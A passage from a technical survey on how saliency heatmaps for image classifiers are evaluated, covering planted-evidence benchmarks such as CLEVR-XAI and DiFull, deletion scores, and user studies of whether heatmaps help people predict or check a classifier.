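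Here $g$ is the network's gradient heatmap and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ shrinks a map to one of several resolutions, $z$ rescales it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only positive values, so the penalty applies to the most important areas. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta_j$ small. The two λs weight the terms. Harmonised versions of VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer were more accurate than the ordinary ones, and their heatmaps were more similar to the human maps.

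The training shapes the same gradient that the evaluation measures, and Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a network's gradients can change greatly while its decisions barely change. A better score therefore does not necessarily mean that the network uses more human-like evidence. But Linsley, Feng and Serre report that harmonised networks also responded to adversarial attacks more like people do and better predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons, so the training probably changed more than how the heatmaps look.

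Researchers still use ClickMe as a benchmark. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies it to classifiers built on a separately trained image-compression network. The study adapts Fel and colleagues' method for computing heatmaps because gradients passing through the compression network could otherwise dominate the result. The alignment score therefore still depends on both the network and the attribution method.

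### Questions about one object among many

When a heatmap disagrees with human marks, the network may have used other evidence or the heatmap may be wrong. Experimenters can help separate these two possibilities by planting the evidence themselves. Arras and colleagues built the CLEVR-XAI dataset for this purpose. It gives a network a computer-generated scene and a written question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each scene contains three to ten simple objects in random positions on a plain grey surface.

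A program produces each question together with its answer and its mask.

1. It places the objects and keeps a list of their positions, shapes, sizes, colours and materials.
2. It builds the question from simple operations, such as finding the cyan objects, keeping the spheres among them and reporting the material.
3. It runs these operations on the list, which gives the correct answer and shows which objects each operation selected.
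4. It draws the scene again without lighting and with a different flat colour for each object, which gives an exact mask of every object.

Arras and colleagues generated 39,761 simple questions about single objects and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparison or spatial relations. Each scene has several questions with different correct masks, so a heatmap that just outlines every object cannot match them all.

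They then measured how much of the heatmap fell inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

$R_{\text{within}}$ is the sum of the heatmap's values inside the mask, and $R_{\text{total}}$ is the sum over the whole picture. The heatmap that highlights only the dog's head would score 1, because this measure does not require a heatmap to cover the whole object. A second measure, rank accuracy, is the share of the $K$ top-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. The table shows averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

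| Heatmap | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
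| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The last column shows why the choice of question matters. Integrated Gradients placed 97% of its values on objects of some kind, but only 71% on the object in question. This difference would not show up in a photograph with a single object. The ranking stayed much the same for complex questions.

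The table shows each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues tuned the methods on this same test. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when its path began at the average colour, but only 0.27 when it began at black, the starting point its inventors recommend. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with its usual settings. Someone who wants to explain a network on ordinary photographs can't tune the methods this way, because they have no masks.

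These scores measure faithfulness only if the network uses the target object. It must do so for questions about colour, because the colour appears only on the object. Scores on those questions were nearly the same as on all simple questions, and the three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on the colour questions. The network also answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, which it could hardly do without using the right object.

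Even so, a perfect heatmap might not score 1, because some of the values outside the mask may be correct. The masks leave out shadows, which can reveal an object's shape, and the network may need information about other objects to find the tiny cyan sphere. LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90 when the network was more than 99.999% confident, so uncertainty about which object is the right one may explain some of the remaining values outside the mask.

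### Photographs in a grid

In grid tests, experimenters plant evidence using ordinary photographs. For the grid pointing game, they arrange four photographs of different categories in a two-by-two grid, give the grid to a network and compute a heatmap for one category. The score is the share of the heatmap's positive values that lie in that category's cell, so an evenly spread heatmap scores 0.25.

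Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the network processes all four photographs together, so if two of them show dogs of different breeds, fur in one cell can raise the score for the breed in the other. A heatmap that marks both dogs may then be right, even though the test penalizes it. They built a stricter test, DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate final stage for each cell. Pixels outside a cell cannot affect that cell's score, so any importance the heatmap gives them must be wrong. To catch methods that mark every dog whether or not the network used it, they put the same category in two opposite corners.

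The two tests gave almost opposite results. On ordinary grids, the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients placed positive values almost as often outside the correct cell as inside it. In DiFull they were nearly perfect, but this was almost guaranteed, because a pixel with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero. Grad-CAM did well on ordinary grids and worse in DiFull, where it highlighted both copies of the repeated category. Because it averages gradients over the whole picture, it cannot distinguish the copy that affected the output from the one that did not. RISE (Petsiuk et al.) did poorly in both tests. Each of its random masks keeps parts of several cells, so it also assigns importance to irrelevant pixels.

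Grad-CAM led on ordinary grids partly because it had an easier task, since it usually explains only the last stage of a network. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied them to that same stage.

Blurring also helped, and on VGG11, heavily blurred Integrated Gradients heatmaps computed for the whole network beat Grad-CAM on ordinary grids. The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how this can happen. Its heatmap values are 10, −9, 3 and 3, so the patch {a, b} receives 10/16, or 63%, of the positive value but contributes only 1/7, or 14%, of the score. Averaging within patches gives 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 3, which lowers the patch's share of the positive value to the correct 14%.

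The grid tests make no holes in the images, so blurring must have made the heatmaps better at showing which regions mattered. In the deletion and retraining tests, blurred heatmaps may have scored better only because connected holes do a different kind of damage. However, blurring gradient times input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, a step that re-centres the values passing between layers.

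### How far the rankings agree with deletion tests

Neither Arras and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues ran a deletion test on their own pictures, so their results can only be compared with deletion tests on other networks and tasks. The rankings partly agree. LRP beat Integrated Gradients, which beat gradient times input, both on CLEVR-XAI and in Blücher and colleagues' tests with symmetric relevance gain. LRP also came first in Samek and colleagues' deletion tests. But deconvolution beat the gradient in those tests and did far worse than the gradient on CLEVR-XAI.

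Results for Grad-CAM differ more. It was in the top three on both deletion and insertion in Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, but last on both CLEVR-XAI measures for target objects. Part of the difference is that its coarse maps fit small objects badly. When only target objects of more than 1,000 pixels were counted, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the gradient's. RISE was also in Nourelahi and colleagues' top three but did poorly on the grids.

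ROAR ranked the methods very differently, with VarGrad near the top and Integrated Gradients below a random order, whereas Integrated Gradients clearly beat VarGrad in CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues suspect that retraining makes the tested network too different from the one being explained. ROAR also favors methods whose removed pixels form connected holes, which could also explain the difference. The CLEVR-XAI results also contradict an earlier check that scrambled a network's weights to see whether its heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation failed that check and Grad-CAM passed.

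These tests only establish which object or cell mattered, so even perfect agreement would leave the main question about scattered pixels unanswered. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge a heatmap inside the correct cell. A network may use only part of a planted object, and the mask does not show which part. A heatmap that highlighted only fifty scattered dots on the cyan sphere would have a mass accuracy of 1, and so would one that highlighted a single patch of the sphere. A wrong heatmap could therefore get a perfect score as long as its errors stayed within the object.

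### Evidence with no object to mark

Some decisions depend on evidence that has no outline. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained detectors to tell genuine photographs in online product reviews from AI-generated ones. Image generators leave statistical patterns that can extend across the whole image. If an image is entirely generated, a mask of its generated pixels covers all of it, so every heatmap gets a perfect mass accuracy.

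A model may use evidence that has nothing to do with what the picture shows. An early detector of generated images scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.7254 when Kuturin and colleagues saved the generated test images in the same file format as the real photographs. The detector had mostly learned to recognise how the files were compressed. No person could have marked that evidence, because it was everywhere in the picture and practically invisible.

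Kuturin and colleagues compared heatmaps with masks for 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region. Each mask marked the region they had asked the tool to change. These masks are unreliable as planted evidence for two reasons. First, the tools also altered pixels elsewhere. For one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region, although for another it was only 0.19%. Second, the final detector recognised only 142 of the 368 edits, and it may not have used the edited region at all when it called an edited photograph real.

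They compared 17 heatmaps with a random one on 200 of the edited photographs and on 60 fully generated images. The table's deletion columns show how much each heatmap's AOPC exceeded that of the random heatmap, with blur as the fill. Overlap is the average precision with which the heatmap ranks pixels in the edited region above the rest. Attention rollout traces how a transformer combines information from different patches. Kuturin and colleagues designed the region ensemble, which combines scores for segments of similar pixels, and pool decomposition, which divides the network's output among patches.

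| Heatmap | Deletion, edited | Deletion, generated | Overlap, edited | Pointing game, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Blob at the centre | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Sliding occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
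| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Pool decomposition | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.138 | 0.240 |

A blob at the centre of the picture, which does not depend on the detector, matched the edited regions about as well as the best real heatmap, but it did not reliably beat random deletion. The edge detector scored highest in the pointing game among the heatmaps that worked on all 200 photographs. Sliding occlusion did very well on deletion but overlapped the edited regions much less than the blob did. Pool decomposition beat the random heatmap on deletion in both sets of pictures but overlapped the edited regions less than the random heatmap did.

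On fully generated images, deleting the centre lowered the score less than deleting random parts. This may be because the evidence lay across the frame instead of on the object, but random deletion could also produce this result by spreading its damage more widely. Blur is also a questionable fill here because it removes fine detail, where traces of generation are likely to be.

The deletion results also depended on the detector and the fill. With an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no heatmap had a measurable advantage over the random one. On that detector, filling deleted pixels with the mean colour instead of blur reversed the sign of the difference between the segment-based heatmaps and the random one. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the final detector. They recommend showing their region ensemble beside the detector's verdict to locate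 edits, not to explain the verdict.

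## Whether heatmaps that pass deletion tests help people

People may use heatmaps to find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong thing, to decide whether to accept its answer, or to predict its next one. Deletion tests don't directly measure whether a heatmap helps with any of these, so researchers have asked people to rate heatmaps or carry out tasks with them. Some have compared the results with automatic scores.

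### Liking a heatmap and learning from it

In the simplest user studies, people say which heatmap they prefer. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 participants ranked four heatmaps of the same classification from most to least helpful, without knowing which method had produced which. In later discussions, they attributed their preference to clear and crisp presentation. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) describes a similar study in which participants marked the relevant parts of artworks and then ranked seven heatmaps. Participants can complete such rankings without learning anything about the network, for instance by judging how crisp each picture looks.

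Other studies give participants a task with a right answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw photographs with at least two objects and had to identify which object a heatmap was meant to explain. This tests whether people can tell what a heatmap's target is, but a heatmap that outlined the right object would pass regardless of which pixels the network had used.

A harder task is to infer from heatmaps what a network relies on. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment with 50 people and models for which the experimenters knew approximately which of two concepts mattered more. Participants looked at four images with their heatmaps and judged which concept mattered more to the model. They were right 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment used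 two attribution methods, and whenever heatmaps from one led participants to the right concept, heatmaps from the other led them to the wrong one.

People who understand a classifier should also be able to predict its output for new images. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped participants notice some features to which a network was sensitive, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

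### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough experiment on prediction, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They collected data from 1,150 people online, 723 of whom passed all the screening. Each participant worked with one classifier and one kind of heatmap, in three sessions.

1. The participant studies five images, each with the classifier's answer and a heatmap.
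2. The participant then sees seven new images without heatmaps and predicts the classifier's answer to each.

Hiding the heatmaps in the second step prevents participants from inferring the answer from the heatmaps themselves. Retrained networks could similarly infer it from the positions of deleted pixels.

A baseline group studied the same images and answers without heatmaps. The usefulness of a heatmap after K training images is the ratio of the two groups' accuracies:

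$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained with heatmaps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained without them. A prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even if the classifier is wrong. Colin and colleagues define the overall utility as the area under the curve of this ratio, and their published values match its average over the three sessions.

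Each of the three datasets represents a different use of heatmaps. In the first, the classifier learned from its training photographs to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguishes leaves from two plant families that people cannot separate by shape. In the third, an ordinary ResNet50 trained on ImageNet has to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confuses. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the classifier's answers shown were wrong, so a participant who named the right animal every time would match the classifier only half the time.

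On the husky photographs, participants who trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers correctly in the first session, compared with 55.7% in the baseline group. The ratio between the groups was 1.39 in that session and 1.29 and 1.34 in the next two, which gives an overall utility of 1.34. In the table, a dagger marks the methods that did significantly better than the baseline, and the control is a heatmap of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier.

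| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Sliding occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Heatmaps helped on the first two datasets but not on the third. The husky result also shows that a heatmap can be useful without matching human expectations. A person would mark the animal, but participants learned from heatmaps that highlighted the background, because the evidence was there and they could recognize it.

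The plain gradient was one of the two least useful heatmaps on the huskies but one of the two most useful on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its usefulness depends on the size of the evidence. A gradient heatmap breaks a large patch of snow into many specks, so the reader cannot tell whether the network used the whole patch or some combination of details. The evidence in a leaf is its veins and edges, which a fine-grained heatmap can show but a coarse one blurs together.

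This is a reasonable explanation for the huskies, where the gap between the gradient and Grad-CAM was large. On the leaves, 1.13 and 1.10 are too close to show that fine heatmaps are better, even though only 1.13 differs significantly from the baseline. By the third session, both groups predicted 82.4% of the answers correctly.

### Utility and the deletion score

Colin and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores could have predicted these results. They plotted each method's utility against its deletion score, reversed so that a high value means a faithful heatmap. They describe the relation as weak and possibly negative, but report no correlation coefficient in the text. On the huskies and the leaves, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The deletion scores also did not explain why heatmaps failed on the foxes.

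Two other measures, the insertion score and μFidelity, did no better. μFidelity correlates heatmap values with the effect of deleting random sets of pixels.

These comparisons involve only six methods per dataset, and in the leaf dataset their utilities all lie between 1.05 and 1.13, so there is little variation to predict. The experiment is good evidence that a high deletion score does not guarantee a useful heatmap, but much weaker evidence that more faithful heatmaps tend to be less useful.

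Graininess could also produce a negative relation between a heatmap's deletion score and its usefulness to people. Grabska-Barwińska found that scattered deletions damage an image wherever they fall, so a grainy heatmap may do well on deletion and still be hard to read. But graininess cannot be the whole explanation, because insertion tends to favour coarse heatmaps and yet did not predict usefulness better than deletion did.

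Colin and colleagues tested whether some heatmaps were too complicated for people by compressing them as JPEG files and using the file size as a measure of complexity. On the huskies, simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful. The leaves gave no clear result. The fox heatmaps were no more complex than the others, so complexity does not explain their failure to help people either.

### Where the network looks and what it sees there

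A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image, but not what it is. If the highlighted area is snow in one picture and grass in the next, the reader can guess the rule. If it is a fox's ear in both, the reader cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the ear's length, its width or the shape of its tip. Colin and colleagues think this is why heatmaps did not help people with the fox images.

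To test the idea, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method ranked highest and measured how similar the patches from the two categories looked. They calculated similarity as 1 − LPIPS, where LPIPS is an automatic measure of the difference between images that approximates human judgement. For the foxes, the similarity was between 0.378 and 0.410 for all six methods. For the huskies and wolves, it was lower, between 0.241 and 0.309. They report a strong relation between similarity and usefulness, and suggest that above some level of similarity, heatmaps stop helping, however faithful or simple they are.

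Their published figures support the first claim better than the second. Across the six methods, the correlation between similarity and utility works out at about −0.97 for the huskies, −0.62 for the leaves and −0.31 for the foxes. But on the leaves, Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, as high as any method's on the foxes, and still helped people significantly, so if there is a threshold, it is not the same for every task.

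The experimenters chose the fox pair, unlike the other datasets, because ResNet50 confuses the two foxes so often. Its mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, whatever the explanation looks like.

Where Colin and colleagues' explanation applies, a better attribution method would not help much. Even a perfectly accurate heatmap that highlighted a fox's ear would not show which property of the ear mattered. Scattered pixels are less informative still, because a dot on the ear does not show whether the network responded to the ear, to its fur or to a pattern that the dot shares with others elsewhere in the picture.

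### Deciding whether the classifier is right

Many users care less about predicting a classifier's answer than about knowing when to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied this decision with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw photographs with a ResNet-34 network's answer and confidence, and decided whether the answer was correct. Some saw only this information, while others also saw one kind of explanation.

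Two of the explanations, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, were heatmaps of the network's decision. Extremal Perturbation searches for a smooth region that keeps the network's confidence as high as possible. The third was a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the network. The last was the three most similar training photographs from the category the network had chosen. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

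| Shown with the answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These figures come from a deliberately hard set of images. The network classified a third of them correctly and another third incorrectly, and it misclassified the rest because the experimenters had altered them to fool it. A participant who rejected every answer the network gave would have been right about two-thirds of the time, more often than any group was on the dog images.

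Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, using a fixed confidence threshold to accept or reject the network's answers was correct 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the answer and its confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On the dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the threshold, which was correct 81.1% of the time. Most participants knew what everyday objects look like but could not tell similar breeds apart, and they did not learn how from heatmaps that highlighted the dog's body.

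There was no significant difference between the three kinds of heatmap on ImageNet, although one of them was unrelated to the network. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, a heatmap unrelated to the network did not help. The tasks differ, because a person checking a label can benefit from a pointer to the main object, while a person predicting a classifier's output needs to know what the classifier uses. Accuracy at checking labels is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything about the network from a heatmap. Participants with the object heatmap also rejected answers more often, which improves accuracy when most answers are wrong.

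Nguyen and colleagues then compared participants' accuracy with three automatic scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with intersection over union, 0.21 with the pointing game, and 0.15 with a score that counts a heatmap as correct if the box derived from it overlaps the hand-drawn one by more than half. In all other cases, the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

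This study did not test deletion, though people often cite it against automatic scores in general. Its correlations come only from photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the right response was always to accept the network's answer, and cases where a good heatmap might have exposed a mistake are left out. Some pictures had as few as two viewers per heatmap, which makes the measured accuracies noisy and would lower any correlation.

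The study provides even less evidence about scattered heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues dropped gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) after a pilot because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful to participants.

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) concludes that other kinds of explanation usually did better than heatmaps, and that the few advantages of heatmaps depended heavily on context. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues with 11 machine learning researchers, those who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps.

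### Ratings and automatic scores

The largest comparison of human ratings with automatic scores is PASTA, a benchmark that Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) present in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. It covers 20 explanation methods, 14 that produce heatmaps and six that produce lists of concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Twenty-four people in India, aged 19 to 37, were trained as raters. Five of them rated each explanation from one to five on six questions, which produced 633,000 ratings.

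For the first two questions, raters judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the category and whether they could trust it. For the next two, they judged whether it was easy to understand and whether people of any background or culture could understand it. For the last two, they saw a slightly altered copy of the image in one case and a strongly altered copy in the other, and judged how much the explanation had changed.

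For the heatmaps, Kazmierczak and colleagues also computed a faithfulness score from two kinds of deletion. Sufficiency is high if the network's confidence hardly changes when the lowest-ranked pixels are altered. Necessity is high if it changes a lot when the highest-ranked pixels are altered. With average changes of $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$, the scores are

$$S = e^{-d_{\text{low}}}, \qquad N = 1 - e^{-d_{\text{high}}}, \qquad F = \frac{2SN}{S + N}$$

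If altering the lowest-ranked pixels changes the confidence by 0.1 on average, and altering the highest-ranked ones changes it by 0.5, then S is 0.90, N is 0.39 and the combined score F is 0.55. Kazmierczak and colleagues compute each score for several amounts of deletion and keep the best value.

The table shows the correlations between automatic scores and the first four ratings. Sparseness is high when a few pixels hold most of the heatmap's total value. Sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap after adding a little random noise to the image.

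| Automatic score | Matches own explanation | Can be trusted | Easy to understand | Understandable to anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness, filled from neighbours | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Faithfulness, black patches | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Faithfulness, uniform noise | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Sparseness | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Sensitivity, uniform noise | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.18 |

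With so many ratings, even tiny correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. People rated sparse heatmaps slightly lower, and rated heatmaps that changed a lot under noise clearly lower. They did not see the noisy versions when they answered these four questions, so they must have responded to something correlated with instability. Visible grain is a likely candidate, although Kazmierczak and colleagues did not test this.

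It is unsurprising that ratings were unrelated to faithfulness, since the raters, like the participants in Cohen and colleagues' study, could not know which pixels the network had used. Kazmierczak and colleagues accept this and regard ratings and automatic scores as measures of different things. The correlations pool results from several networks, whose confidence may differ, so the relation within any one network could be somewhat stronger.

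### Scattered pixels and regions for the same decision

None of these experiments isolates how scattered pixels in a heatmap affect the reader. Doing so would require showing people two equally accurate heatmaps of the same decision, one made of single pixels and one of regions, and testing what they learn from each. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

The closest study to this question is *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* by Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025). They divided 166 graduates in information technology into three groups and showed each group heatmaps from a different method (Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation). LIME highlights whole segments of the picture, while guided backpropagation mostly traces fine edges. Among other tasks, participants used the heatmaps to estimate how often the classifier was right about a category.

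The three groups did not differ in how much they trusted the classifier or how satisfied they were with the heatmaps. Grad-CAM improved participants' performance most, but guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues predicted that people would prefer guided backpropagation and do better with it, because they thought human vision favours edges over surfaces. Some automatic scores were related to how well people understood the classifier, but often in the opposite direction from what was expected.

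The result is consistent with the husky result, where coarse heatmaps taught people more than fine ones. But guided backpropagation highlights edges, which usually follow the outline of something recognisable, so its heatmaps are a poor substitute for meaningless dots. The three methods differ in accuracy as well as appearance. The check with scrambled weights showed that guided backpropagation does not always depend on what the network has learned.

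Other recent studies leave out scattered heatmaps or change more than the heatmap. *ShapBPT* compares only heatmaps made of regions. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue that single pixels mean little on their own, and build heatmaps from connected shapes that they can describe in words, such as a small circle or a large elongated structure. They report that users preferred these to standard heatmaps. Describing the shapes addresses part of the "what" that Colin and colleagues found missing, but the preference does not show that users could better predict the network's behavior.

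In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient heatmaps from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with added smoothing. They judged whether each heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the answer. Because the heatmaps came from three networks, a higher rating could reflect a change in the evidence the network used as well as in how grainy the heatmap looked.

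### The case for leaving people out

Defenders of tests without human participants can accept nearly all of these results, because a low utility does not show that a heatmap is unfaithful. If a network relies on scattered pixels like those that Carter and colleagues showed to people, people will learn almost nothing from an accurate heatmap. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a list of all the network's parameters, which would be a completely faithful explanation that nobody could understand.

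The opposite error, favouring heatmaps because they look right, is more dangerous. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, warn that judging heatmaps by eye can mislead, because some methods produce attractive heatmaps that depend on neither the network nor its training data. Ancona and colleagues had already warned that viewers favour what they expect to see, which *AttributionLab* (2023) calls confirmation bias. Viewers who favour heatmaps that do not depend on the network will miss the faulty networks they most need to find.

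Kazmierczak and colleagues give an example of what happens when ratings become the goal. They trained a program to predict their raters' scores and used it to adjust the heatmaps of RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues. RISE weights each random mask by the network's score for the masked image. The adjusted version mixes in the predicted rating:

$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{rating}} + (1 - \lambda)\, S_{\text{network}}$$

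A small λ made the heatmaps slightly tidier. With λ set to 1, the network's score no longer counted, and the heatmaps highlighted invented areas and left out other areas. Kazmierczak and colleagues caution that such an explanation would reflect only preference, not how the network behaves.

These objections apply fully to ratings, but only partly to the experiment by Colin and colleagues. Their participants had to predict the classifier's answers, including its mistakes, so a heatmap they merely liked would not have raised their accuracy. A heatmap that nobody can learn from fails at one of the main purposes of an explanation, even if it is faithful and does well on deletion tests.

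Even so, a high utility does not prove that a heatmap is faithful. Suppose every wolf photograph contains both snow and pine trees, and the network uses only the trees. A heatmap that wrongly highlighted the snow would still let people predict all the network's answers correctly. A developer who trusted it might collect wolf photographs with pine trees but no snow, and end up with a network that has the same fault.
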